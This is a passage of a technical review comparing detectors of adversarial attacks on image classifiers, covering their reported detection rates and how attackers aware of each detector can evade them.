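The signature also depends on how the model was trained. Zhou and Patel compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two versions adversarially trained with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. In the adversarially trained models, the average cosine in the ARC matrix was much higher to begin with, and the ARC vectors of clean and attacked images were almost inseparable. They give no detection rates for these models but describe the detector as incompatible with adversarial training.

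They attribute this to the models' very linear response to clean images and cite Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, who measured this on small CIFAR-10 networks. For a change z to an image x, they computed

|φ(x + z) − φ(x) − J(x)z|,

where φ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer and J its Jacobian. This is the error of a linear prediction. In ordinary networks it grew quickly with the size of z, while in adversarially trained ones it stayed small for changes up to about the training budget, even in adversarial directions.

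Roth and colleagues also counted how many ReLUs kept their state when they added random noise to an image. Adversarial training increased this number around real images, so the linear pieces there were larger, but it had no effect around random inputs. This fits the ResNet-50 result, since the probe stays close to a real image.

The Jacobian's largest singular value, which is the most that the network can amplify a small change, also differed between the networks. In an ordinary network it became large as the input moved away from an image, but it stayed low in an adversarially trained one. This gives some support to the idea that longer gradients explain the higher cosines around attacked images, though the support is indirect because the measurement concerns a hidden layer and not the individual logits.

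Other training methods encourage linearity directly. Qin and colleagues penalised the non-linearity of the loss around training images and reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks with a budget of 4/255. The detector would probably fail on a model trained this way too.

### Exceptions among robust training methods

Not every form of adversarial training makes gradients steadier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, studied networks trained on FGSM images. They defined gradient alignment as the average of

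cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y)),

where η is random noise within the budget. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass through the training data. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to resist FGSM by making its gradients a poor guide to nearby points.

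A network with only one convolutional layer and four filters can collapse in the same way. In one such network, a filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They prevented the collapse by adding a penalty of 1 minus the cosine to the training loss, which made FGSM training about three times slower. The penalty should remove much of the contrast between clean and attacked images, because it acts on the same kind of quantity that the detector measures.

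*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a more puzzling exception. Durgule trained one small network normally on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and two on PGD versions of the images, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. He then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network with 20 steps and a budget of 0.1, and measured the cosine between the loss gradients at successive steps.

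| Network | Cosine at the first step | Later steps | Accuracy under PGD, budget 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Moderate | Falls | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, budget 0.1 | 0.758 | Stays high | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD training, budget 0.2 | 0.198 | Rises | 75.3% | 68.2% |

As Zhou and Patel would expect, the network trained with a budget of 0.1 has steady gradients from the start. The network trained with a budget of 0.2 is more robust, but its gradients are much less steady. Durgule suggests that the larger budget produced a flatter loss surface, on which the attack takes time to settle on a direction. That is plausible, since small variations in the surface can greatly change the direction of a short gradient, but he does not report the gradients' lengths.

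The ordinary network is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Patel's account because its gradients agree less as the attack proceeds, whereas the sequel attack effect requires them to agree more. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that larger perturbations correlated less with the gradient at the original image, and that some pointed partly against it.

Durgule's results do not refute the detector, because he measured loss gradients, while the detector uses logit gradients. His steps were also about three times as large as the probe's, and he studied only one small architecture on one simple dataset. He did not run a fresh probe from clean and attacked images. But his two robust networks had the same architecture and training method, and differed only in budget. A defender therefore can't assume that the detector will fail on every adversarially trained model or work on every ordinary one.

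## Other detectors that attack the input or read its gradients

Some detectors that predate Zhou and Patel's also attack each incoming image to find out whether someone has already attacked it. They count how many steps the new attack needs, or measure how far it moves the image. Most rely on the attacked image lying just across a decision boundary, the surface where the model's predicted class changes. Gradient consistency instead requires the model to respond almost linearly around the attacked image, however far that image is from the nearest boundary.

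This difference largely determines which attacks each detector can catch. The boundary-based detectors date from 2019 to 2021, and their results are outdated because they apply to the networks and attacks of that time. GradID and TRAIT, two detectors from 2025, measure other quantities.

### How few steps a new attack needs

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) run an attack such as BIM on the incoming image and count the steps until the predicted class changes. They treat a low count as suspicious. They reason that training pushes decision boundaries away from ordinary images, while an attacker who wants a small change has little reason to go far past a boundary. A new attack can then quickly push the attacked image back across it.

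They checked this on 100 CIFAR-10 images with CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest change that would alter the prediction. CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per image, so the detector uses step counts instead. The table shows the CLEVER estimates and, from a separate test, the AUC of a detector that counts BIM steps. JSMA is an attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible.

| Input | Estimated smallest change that alters the prediction | AUC of the step count |
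|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.385 | – |
| FGSM | 0.274 | 0.712 |
| BIM | 0.033 | 0.864 |
| JSMA | 0.013 | 0.955 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0005 | 0.998 |

The step count works better when an attack leaves the image closer to a decision boundary. FGSM doesn't stop at the boundary, which probably explains the low AUC for detecting it. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the low AUC to the classifier, which was only 80.3% accurate and easy to attack even from clean images. On a better CIFAR-10 model, the AUC for FGSM was 0.899.

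To set the alarm, they count the steps n for 1,000 clean images and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then flag an image if

(n − μ) / σ < −1.28,

which gives false alarms on about 10% of clean images if the counts follow a normal distribution. This version needs no attacked images. Another version looks at the 100 most similar step counts among 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, and its accuracy was about the same.

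The false alarms are a serious weakness. In one test with BIM as the probe, the detector caught 93.0% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but the cut-off allowed false alarms on up to 26% of clean images. On ImageNet, it caught 95.2% of attacks, with false alarms on 10.4% of clean images. If 1% of inputs were attacked, only about 3% of the alarms on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet would be for actual attacks.

However, the method is fast. A clean image took an average of 65 queries to the model on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The defender can also stop the probe at the cut-off, which was 35 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet, because an image that reaches it will pass.

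### When many steps are suspicious

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, used the opposite rule, flagging images that need many steps. They combined it with a noise test, so their detector measures three things:

- how much the predicted probabilities change when it adds random noise to the image
- how many PGD steps it takes to reach a chosen other class
- how many PGD steps it takes to reach any other class.

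An alarm follows if any of these values is above its threshold.

The noise test is meant to catch ordinary attacks. If an image lies just across a boundary, noise can easily push it back and change the probabilities. An attacker who knows this can move the image deeper into the wrong class, where noise has little effect, but the image is then further from the other classes and needs more steps to reach them. Yu and colleagues argue that natural images pass both tests because they are robust to noise but close to a boundary with every other class.

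They tested this trade-off on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101, using an attack designed to pass the noise test. After about 100 steps, the attacked images' response to noise began to overlap with that of clean images. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to reach another class began to rise above the clean range.

Yu and colleagues' detector caught 97.6% of PGD attacks that did not try to evade it, at a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and a false positive rate of 5%. Zhou and Patel's detector caught 13.2% of attacks at 8/255 on ResNet-152, with a false positive rate of 1.4%. The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues used targeted attacks and a different network, but the difference in false positive rates is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

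Yu and colleagues also attacked all three tests together, with a much larger budget of 0.1. On ImageNet, the detector still caught at least 49% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 20%, and at least 26% at a rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 37% and 19% at the same false positive rates. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector on data like CIFAR-10, where models tolerate less noise and images lie further from the decision boundaries. A later adaptive attack defeated the detector.

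Checking a clean image took about five seconds, mostly because the search for any other class could run for up to 1,000 steps on ImageNet. That search averaged 4.5 seconds on clean images and 0.14 seconds on PGD images. The PGD images were therefore normal by Yu and colleagues' rule but would be highly suspicious by Zhao and colleagues' rule. Some of the difference in search time may be deliberate, since the adaptive attack in the 2019 paper is designed to produce images that change class after a single step.

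The two rules are compatible if attacked images can be either closer to a boundary than clean ones or further away. An attack that barely succeeds leaves the image very close to the boundary, while one designed to make the model confidently wrong can move it far past. A defender who counts steps should therefore consider flagging both unusually low and unusually high counts.

### How far a counter attack moves the image

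A detector can also measure how far the new attack moves the image, instead of counting steps. Worzyk and Kramer proposed this in 2018. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) explains the method mathematically for Carlini–Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the model. The detector runs another Carlini–Wagner attack on the incoming image and flags the image if its class changes after only a short move.

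The proof covers L2 attacks on ReLU networks. A successful attack converges to a point x* on the boundary, because from anywhere beyond it the attack could still reduce the change by moving back. Suppose the attacker stops within a distance ε of x*. If the counter attack takes small enough steps and stays within the linear pieces that meet at x*, it crosses the boundary without ever going further than 3ε from x*. The counter attack therefore moves the image by at most

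ε + 3ε = 4ε.

As the attacker runs more iterations to make the change smaller, ε shrinks towards zero, while a clean image's distance to the boundary stays the same. The attack therefore becomes easier to detect, and the detector's AUC approaches 1.

In experiments with 1,000 iterations for both attacks, the detector's AUC for L2 attacks was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 on ImageNet. With a threshold chosen for high accuracy, the detector caught 96.1% of the CIFAR-10 attacks and falsely flagged 3.8% of clean images. For L∞ attacks, it caught 98.2% but falsely flagged 16.0% of clean images. Gradient consistency misses almost all Carlini–Wagner attacks.

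The counter attack also often recovers the original label. After an untargeted L2 attack, it returned 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of ImageNet images to the class the model had predicted before the attack. The rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.3% for targeted attacks, probably because the nearest boundary was more often with a class other than the original.

These results are little evidence of how well the method detects PGD. Rottmann and colleagues warn that their argument may not apply to attacks that don't minimise the change, and all their experiments use Carlini–Wagner attacks. The method is also slow, because one counter attack takes 1,000 iterations and may have to run several times to find a suitable balance between a small change and a wrong class. For a ten-class model this takes far more computation than gradient consistency, although for 1,000 classes it may take less.

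### Attacks that go beyond the boundary

A PGD attack can keep raising the loss after the model has made a mistake, so it may end far from the decision boundary. Suppose a linear model misclassifies a cat image as a dog once every pixel value has moved 3/255 in the harmful direction. A Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past this point, and a counter attack with steps of 1/255 needs one step to undo it. PGD with a budget of 8/255 moves each pixel another 5/255. Undoing it takes about five steps, while attacking the clean image takes about three. A detector that flags low step counts would therefore rank the PGD image as less suspicious than the clean one.

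Real networks have many boundaries, and the BIM images that Zhao and colleagues tested lay much closer to one than clean images did. But Zhao and colleagues also showed that an attacker can change this by raising the Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence setting, κ, which specifies how far the wrong class's logit must lead all the others. On MNIST, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the average number of steps that a new attack needed from 1.0 to 42.6, while the L2 size of the original change grew only from 1.71 to 2.53. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 0 to 6 increased the step count from 1.4 to 24.5.

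Even at κ = 20, only about 3% of the MNIST attacks got past the step count. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean images and flags inputs it reconstructs badly, caught all of those. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues tested evasion only on an adversarially trained model, with the L2 change limited to 1.6. The detector cut the success rate of attacks with κ = 0 from 72% to 0%, and attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time at any setting of κ. These results don't show how well the detector would resist high-confidence attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, where such attacks need smaller changes. Rottmann and colleagues left the confidence setting to future work.

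Gradient consistency has almost the opposite strengths to step counting. It works best after 100 steps with a budget of 16/255, when an image may be well past the boundary, and it misses most attacks that stop after five steps. Images from such short attacks probably lie closer to a boundary, so step counting is more likely to catch them. Step counting also seems usable on adversarially trained models, where gradient consistency barely separates clean and attacked images. A defender who expects both short and long attacks has good reason to run both detectors, though together they would raise more false alarms than either alone.

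### Gradient directions after a small change

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, also compare directions, but they expect them to agree around a clean image and disagree around an attacked one. Their method works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the incoming image with a little random noise. From a collection of clean images, retrieve the one in the predicted class that the network represents most similarly.
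2. From each of these three images, take one small FGSM step away from each of the four most likely classes.
3. Record how each step changes the network's logits and the features in the layer before them.
4. For each class, compute the angles between the changes for the three images, and pass the results to a classifier made of 30 decision trees.

If an attack has made the model classify a picture of a cat as a dog, the detector compares that picture with one of a real dog. The steps should affect the two pictures differently, because the attacked one still has much in common with a cat.

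This need not contradict Zhou and Patel, because the two methods measure different things. Wu and colleagues compare how a step changes the features, while Zhou and Patel compare which pixels affect a logit. Suppose a model takes two pixels as input and has two classes, and the gradients of its cat and dog logits are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at one image, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) at another. A step of size ε away from "cat" lowers the cat logit by ε and raises the dog logit by ε at both images. The changes in the logits at the two images therefore have a cosine of 1, although the gradients of the cat logit have a cosine of 0. Wu and colleagues also compare an image with a noisy copy, and Zhou and Patel found no sequel attack effect when they probed with noise.

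The detector performed very well against attackers who ignored it. The AUC for PGD was 0.997 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, and 0.999 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. Training the detector only on FGSM images left both figures unchanged, but lowered the AUC for Carlini–Wagner attacks on a DenseNet-121, another ImageNet model, from 0.910 to 0.837. These tests included only attacks that had fooled the classifier.

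The method takes little computation. With three images and four classes, it needs 12 backward passes and 15 forward passes, plus the search for a similar image, and the number of passes doesn't grow with the total number of classes. But it needs much more data than Zhou and Patel's 50 images. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues used 20,000 reference images and another 10,000 to train the detector.

They also tried an attack that optimised the detector's scores and the classifier's error together, on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.1. It fooled the classifier in 54–60% of cases and reduced the detector's AUC to 0.62–0.64, which is not much better than guessing. The larger budget may account for part of the drop.

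### The dimension of parameter gradients

GradID, from December 2025, uses parameter gradients, which describe how the loss changes with the model's weights instead of with the image. It measures their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate each point within a set. Beads on a curved wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number gives a bead's position along the wire.

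One way to estimate this dimension is to count neighbours. If the points are spread evenly, the number within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as rᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling the distance doubles the count when d is 1 and quadruples it when d is 2. A single gradient has no intrinsic dimension, so a detector needs other gradients to compare it with.

GradID's reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 is above 92%, mainly against non-adaptive attacks. This is well above the rate for gradient consistency at 8/255, but a fair comparison would need the same attacks, budgets and false positive rate. GradID also relies on a different assumption, that attacked images change the pattern of the parameter gradients. They need not lie near a boundary or in a linear region.

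### Losses over the course of training

In *From Pixels to Trajectory*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) present TRAIT, which saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training data and later runs every incoming image through all the copies. This produces a sequence of losses for each image, one for each stage of training, without attacking the image or computing any gradients. Gao and colleagues assume that attacked inputs come from a different distribution than clean ones and therefore produce different sequences.

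Gao and colleagues used the true labels to plot the losses of 1,000 clean and 1,000 FGSM images on about 100 saved copies of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and the two sets of curves differed clearly. A detector doesn't have the true label, so TRAIT uses the final model's output in its place. If an attack has turned a cat into a "dog", TRAIT measures how far the earlier copies' outputs are from "dog". Some of those copies may still classify the image as a cat, because the attacker tailored the change to the final model. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but it also suggests that attacks which transfer well between models could be harder to detect.

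Without the true labels, the loss sequences of clean and attacked images overlap heavily, so TRAIT processes them further. An autoencoder first compresses each sequence and removes noise. A Fourier transform then measures how much of the remaining signal is slow fluctuation and how much is fast. Finally, a network trained only on clean images flags any result that falls outside the normal range.

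Gao and colleagues report detection rates above 97%, and often around 99%, with false alarms on 1% of clean inputs. Their tests covered 12 attacks and nine datasets of images, text, audio and numerical time series. At these rates, if 1% of inputs were attacked, about half of TRAIT's alarms would be for real attacks, compared with 18% for gradient consistency on ResNet-18. Their basic threat model gives the attacker full access to the final model but not to the saved copies. They report that TRAIT remains effective in adaptive tests that relax this restriction.

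With 100 saved copies, each input takes 100 forward passes. That is somewhat more computation than gradient consistency needs for ten classes, but far less than for 1,000. The copies of a ResNet-18 would take up about 4.5 GB. The main obstacle is getting the copies, because someone who downloads a finished model or investigates another company's system usually has no access to earlier versions.

### Choosing a detector

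Which detectors a defender can use depends on the available data and access to the model. A defender who trained the model and kept the earlier versions can use TRAIT, which has the best reported combination of detection and false alarms. With only the finished model and about 1,000 clean images, a defender can look for attacks that stop near a boundary by counting steps, which takes little compute. Gradient consistency makes most sense for an investigator who has only a few dozen images and suspects a long PGD attack with a large budget.

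| Detector | Quantity measured | Training data | Passes per input | Adaptive test reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Patel | Agreement between logit gradients along a probe attack | 50 clean images and 50 attacked copies for each budget | 70 backward for 10 classes, 7,000 for 1,000 classes | Partly, with a changed attack loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | Steps until the class changes (few are suspicious) | 1,000 clean images | On average 65 queries for a clean CIFAR-10 image, 4 for ImageNet | Yes, with high-confidence attacks and an added defence |
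| Yu and colleagues | Response to noise, and steps to other classes (many are suspicious) | Clean images to set three thresholds | Up to 1,200 attack steps on ImageNet | Yes |
| Rottmann and colleagues | Distance that a counter attack moves the image | Images to set one threshold | 1,000 attack iterations or more | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Agreement between the effects of FGSM steps on three images | 20,000 reference and 10,000 training images for CIFAR-10 | 12 backward and 15 forward | Yes |
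| GradID | Intrinsic dimension of parameter gradients | Other gradients for comparison | At least 1 backward | Results mainly for non-adaptive attacks |
| TRAIT | Sequence of losses on saved copies of the model | Clean inputs only | About 100 forward with 100 copies | Yes |

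## What an attacker who knows the detector can do

An attacker who knows that a defender measures gradient consistency can choose an attack that doesn't produce the signature the detector looks for. Zhou and Patel concede that this is much easier than hiding the signature. In their tests, Carlini–Wagner attacks reduced all three models' accuracy to 0.0%, while the detector flagged at most 2.3% of the altered images.

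The attacker may not need a different algorithm. Stopping BIM after five steps was enough on most ResNet-18 images, though a defender who also counts steps to a decision boundary might catch those attacks.

### Checking images before sending them

An attacker with a copy of the model and the detector can also test every image before sending it. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) argues that this defeats any detector that always gives the same answer for the same image, even one that catches 99.9% of attacks. The attacker makes a few thousand attacked images and sends only the few that pass.

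Gradient consistency is vulnerable to this because the probe and the SVMs involve no randomness. On ResNet-18, the SVM for 16/255 misses 20.8% of BIM images at that budget, so an attacker needs about five attempts on average to find one that passes. Each check takes about 1.3 seconds on Zhou and Patel's graphics card. On the Swin Transformer, the detector caught 98.4% of PGD images at the same budget, so an attacker needs about 60 attempts on average. Each ImageNet check takes 131 seconds or more, so those attempts take at least two hours, but the attacker has to do this search only once.

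These averages are relevant to an attacker who can use any picture. Someone who needs a particular picture to pass the detector can try PGD from different random starting points, but Zhou and Patel do not report how much the detector's decision varies with the starting point.

The attacker doesn't need the defender's SVMs either. Zhou and Patel see an advantage in needing only 50 clean images to train an SVM, but this also makes it easy for an attacker to train a substitute. The substitute's boundary would differ slightly from the defender's, so the attacker would keep only images that the substitute accepts by a clear margin.

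To defend against an attacker who knows the detector, Fisher and colleagues build a large family of detectors and pick one or more at random for each input. Each detector averages the activity of a few dozen neurons. This approach requires detectors that are fast and don't all miss the same images. Gradient consistency would be difficult to randomise in this way, because a probe with a different norm or loss can lose the signature altogether, and probes that differ only in details such as step size would probably make many of the same mistakes.

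Random choice also gives an attacker a reason to resubmit the same image. If a randomly chosen detector misses a certain image 1% of the time, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a similar problem in a randomised classifier that misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time. A defender who uses random detectors therefore has to limit repeated submissions.

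### Two attacks designed for other detectors

Zhou and Patel tested their detector against two adaptive attacks, logit matching and interpolation, both of which Tramèr and colleagues designed to defeat other detectors.

Logit matching targets a detector that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed in 2019, which adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change too much. PGD images stand out in this test partly because the model is far more confident about them than about clean images. To avoid this, the attacker chooses a clean image from another class and changes the attacked image until its logits are similar to the clean image's. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this fooled the classifier every time. The detector had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these images, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

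The interpolation attack defeated the detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, which flags images that react strongly to noise or need many steps to reach another class. Tramèr and colleagues first made an attacked image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched for a mixture of that image and the original that passed both tests. This cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The detector might have done better with a standard PGD step, because its code left out the sign function, which made the number of steps a poor measure of an image's distance from the boundary.

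Zhou and Patel's results at a budget of 16/255 were much better for the defender. The last column below is calculated from their figures. Where they do not report how detection and misclassification overlap, it shows a range.

| Model | Attack | Detection rate | Accuracy under attack | Misclassified and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BIM | 79.2% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Logit matching | 48.0% | 38.0% | 31.8–52.0% |
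| ResNet-18 | Interpolation | 74.4% | 6.0% | 19.6–25.6% |
| ResNet-152 | BIM | 91.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Logit matching | 91.4% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Interpolation | 90.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Swin Transformer | BIM | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Swin Transformer | Logit matching | 90.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Swin Transformer | Interpolation | 97.7% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

Logit matching helps the attacker on two of the three models. On the Swin Transformer, more than four times as many images get past the detector as with BIM. The label correction, which relabels flagged images as the least likely class, also fails there. It raised accuracy to 97.9% after a BIM attack but left it at 0.0% after logit matching. This is expected, because the logit matching objective doesn't push the true class into last place.

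Zhou and Patel's version of logit matching on ResNet-18 also seems weak. The classifier still labeled 46.3% of the images correctly at 8/255, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero on a different CIFAR-10 network with the same budget. A better-tuned version would fool the classifier more often, though it might be easier to detect.

The interpolation results have a more serious problem. Zhou and Patel say these results show that the detector still works on images close to the decision boundary. But for essentially every image flagged on the Swin Transformer, the true class was the least likely of the 1,000. At the boundary of the true class, that class is tied for most likely, so it cannot be the least likely. Most of these images must have been well inside the wrong class's region, so the test shows little about images near the boundary.

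Neither attack tries to lower gradient consistency. The search in the original interpolation attack worked because it checked each mixture against the detector it was trying to evade. The equivalent here would be to search for a misclassified mixture whose ARC vector looks clean. Tramèr and colleagues warn against this kind of borrowing, having found that researchers often reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without adapting them to the new one.

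### The 4.1-hour estimate

Zhou and Patel describe a direct attack on their feature but did not run it. The attack would raise the classifier's loss while lowering the norm of the ARC matrix, the square root of the sum of its 49 squared cosines. They argue that this would take too much computation because it requires Hessians. A logit's Hessian is the table of its second derivatives, which describe how each entry of the logit's gradient changes with each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million.

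In their estimate, each step of the attack needs seven Jacobians, to find the class with the steadiest gradients, and seven Hessians for that class. They measured 0.187 seconds for a Jacobian and 20.959 seconds for a Hessian on ResNet-18. An attack with 100 steps would therefore take

100 × 7 × (0.187 + 20.959) ≈ 14,802 seconds,

or 4.1 hours per image. For ImageNet, a single Hessian would fill 84.4 GiB of memory.

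The attack does need second derivatives, but it doesn't need the whole table. Let u and v be a logit's gradients at two probe points, and c their cosine. If u changes slightly, c changes at the rate

a = (v/|v| − c · u/|u|) / |u|.

In the earlier two-pixel example, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), a is (0, 0.6). Turning u towards v raises the cosine, but lengthening u doesn't change it.

To find how the cosine depends on the pixels at the first point, the attacker multiplies a by the Hessian H at that point. The result, Ha, is called a Hessian-vector product and has only 3,072 entries. A computer can calculate it without building H, because Ha is the gradient of the number a · ∇f(x) with a held constant. This takes one more backward pass, through the calculation that produced the gradient.

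The effects of all the cosines involving one probe point add up to a single vector a for that point, so each step of the attack needs seven products. The probe's own movements add nothing to the derivative because they depend only on the signs of gradients, which stay the same under a sufficiently small change to the image.

Zhou and Patel's timings give a rough idea of the cost. Their script builds the Hessian one row at a time, and a row takes about as much work as one product. Dividing 20.959 seconds by 3,072 gives about 0.007 seconds, so the 100 steps would take

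100 × 7 × (0.187 + 0.007) ≈ 136 seconds.

That is less than 1% of their estimate, though it is calculated rather than measured. The Jacobians account for about 131 of the 136 seconds.

Computing the Jacobians would still be slow on ImageNet. At the earlier rate of 131 seconds for seven Jacobians, 100 steps would take at least 3.6 hours, almost all of it spent comparing 1,000 classes. An attacker who repeated this comparison only every ten steps would need about a tenth of the time. The memory problem largely disappears because a product for an ImageNet image takes 0.6 MB, although the computer must also store intermediate results from the network.

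Researchers already differentiate gradient cosines at scale. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's alignment penalty requires the same kind of second derivative, taken with respect to the weights instead of the pixels, and the slowdown was far from prohibitive.

### When the second derivatives are zero

The faster calculation has a different problem on ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, which use ReLUs. Within each linear piece of such a network, a logit's gradient is constant, so its second derivatives are exactly zero. They are undefined at the borders between pieces, but an image almost never lies exactly on one. The Hessian that took 21 seconds to compute would therefore be all zeros, and so would every Hessian-vector product. The attack could still raise the classifier's loss, but the second derivatives would give it no direction for lowering the cosines.

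The cosines change in jumps. Consider a logit f = |x₁| + x₂, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. Its gradient is (−1, 1) when x₁ is negative and (1, 1) when x₁ is positive. Suppose the detector compares the gradient at x₁ with the gradient at x₁ + 0.2. The cosine is 1 if both points are on the same side of zero and 0 if they are on opposite sides. For an image with x₁ = 0.05, the derivative of the cosine is zero, so a gradient-based attack can't use it to choose a direction, even though lowering x₁ to −0.05 would reduce the cosine from 1 to 0.

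Such a zero derivative shows only that one search method fails, and other methods may still find evading images easily. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the model's output jump after tiny changes to the image, so its gradients are useless for predicting the effect of larger changes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the designers had reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary ResNet-18 with this defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues cut these figures to 0% and 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step.

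An attacker could estimate how the cosines respond to input changes large enough to cross several linear pieces of the model. The attacker could also replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation when calculating derivatives, though Tramèr and colleagues caution that such approximations work only when the real function is already almost smooth.

An attack that relies on estimates would take longer than 136 seconds. If the attacker measured the cosines for one class at 100 nearby images in each of 100 steps, the attack would take about 22 minutes on Zhou and Patel's card, because each measurement needs seven gradients, which together take about 0.13 seconds. Checking all ten classes every time would take 3.6 hours, close to their original estimate but for a different reason. Batching would shorten both times. It is unknown whether 100 measurements per step would be enough.

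The Swin Transformer doesn't have this problem, because its smooth activation functions give it nonzero second derivatives. It may therefore be the easiest model to attack directly, even though the detector works best on it.

Zhou and Patel may also have chosen a harder goal than necessary for their hypothetical attack. The attacker only has to move the ARC vector to the clean side of the SVMs' boundaries, and clean images already have fairly high cosines on ResNet-18. One difficulty for the attacker is that the detector keeps the class with the highest mean, so lowering the cosines for one class may just lead the detector to keep one of the other 999 classes in an ImageNet model.

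Nobody appears to have published a test of a direct attack on this feature, so its resistance to one is unknown. The nearest equivalent is in *AdvCheck* (2023), which presents a detector based on gradients at a layer inside the network. *AdvCheck* also tests an attack that tries to fool the classifier while making these gradients resemble those of clean images, and reports that detection remained high on 1,000 attacked images. The gradients' distribution came to look much like that of clean images, but their range was still clearly different. This is modest evidence that gradient features can be difficult to imitate. It could equally mean that the attack was incomplete, since an attacker who noticed the difference in range would try to remove that too.

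### How other detectors fared

Past work on adversarial detection gives little reason to trust a detector that nobody has attacked directly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the ten flagged 98% of ordinary attacks on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it together with the classifier, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger than without the detector. On CIFAR-10, the increase was less than 5%.

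By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 that they examined, including the detectors they defeated with logit matching and interpolation. One detector, which used a separate adversarially trained network for each class, kept some of its accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand attack, but with a better loss function they lowered its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

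Detectors are hard to attack because the attacker must fool the classifier and also evade the detector. The usual method adds the classifier's loss to the detector's score, with a weight that is difficult to choose. Bryniarski and colleagues found that such attacks often use up the perturbation budget on one goal after they have already achieved it. An attack that adds the norm of the ARC matrix to the loss, as Zhou and Patel propose, could fail for this reason and make the detector look stronger than it is.

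Bryniarski and colleagues instead work on one goal at a time. Their selective attack follows the classifier's gradient until the image gets the chosen wrong label, and then the detector's gradient. Their orthogonal attack also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other goal. In 2021, they used these methods on four detectors that nobody had broken before:

| Detector | What it looks for | Earlier attack success | Success of the better new attack |
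|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Activations similar to those of planted patterns | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activations in the network's dense layers | At most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement between the model and a transformed copy | At most 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | Disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

The new success rates are for targeted attacks with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) against detectors that falsely flag 5% of clean images. With a budget of about 8/255, every attack succeeded against all four detectors.

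Two of these detectors share features with gradient consistency. Honeypot also relies on a cosine, though between activations, and the cosine did not protect it. The steganalysis detector counts rounded differences between pixels, and rounding makes derivatives zero, much as a ReLU network's linear pieces do. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting with a differentiable version and attacked that. However, they tested a simplified copy of the detector, and differentiating a count of pixel differences is probably easier than predicting how a deep network's gradients will change direction.

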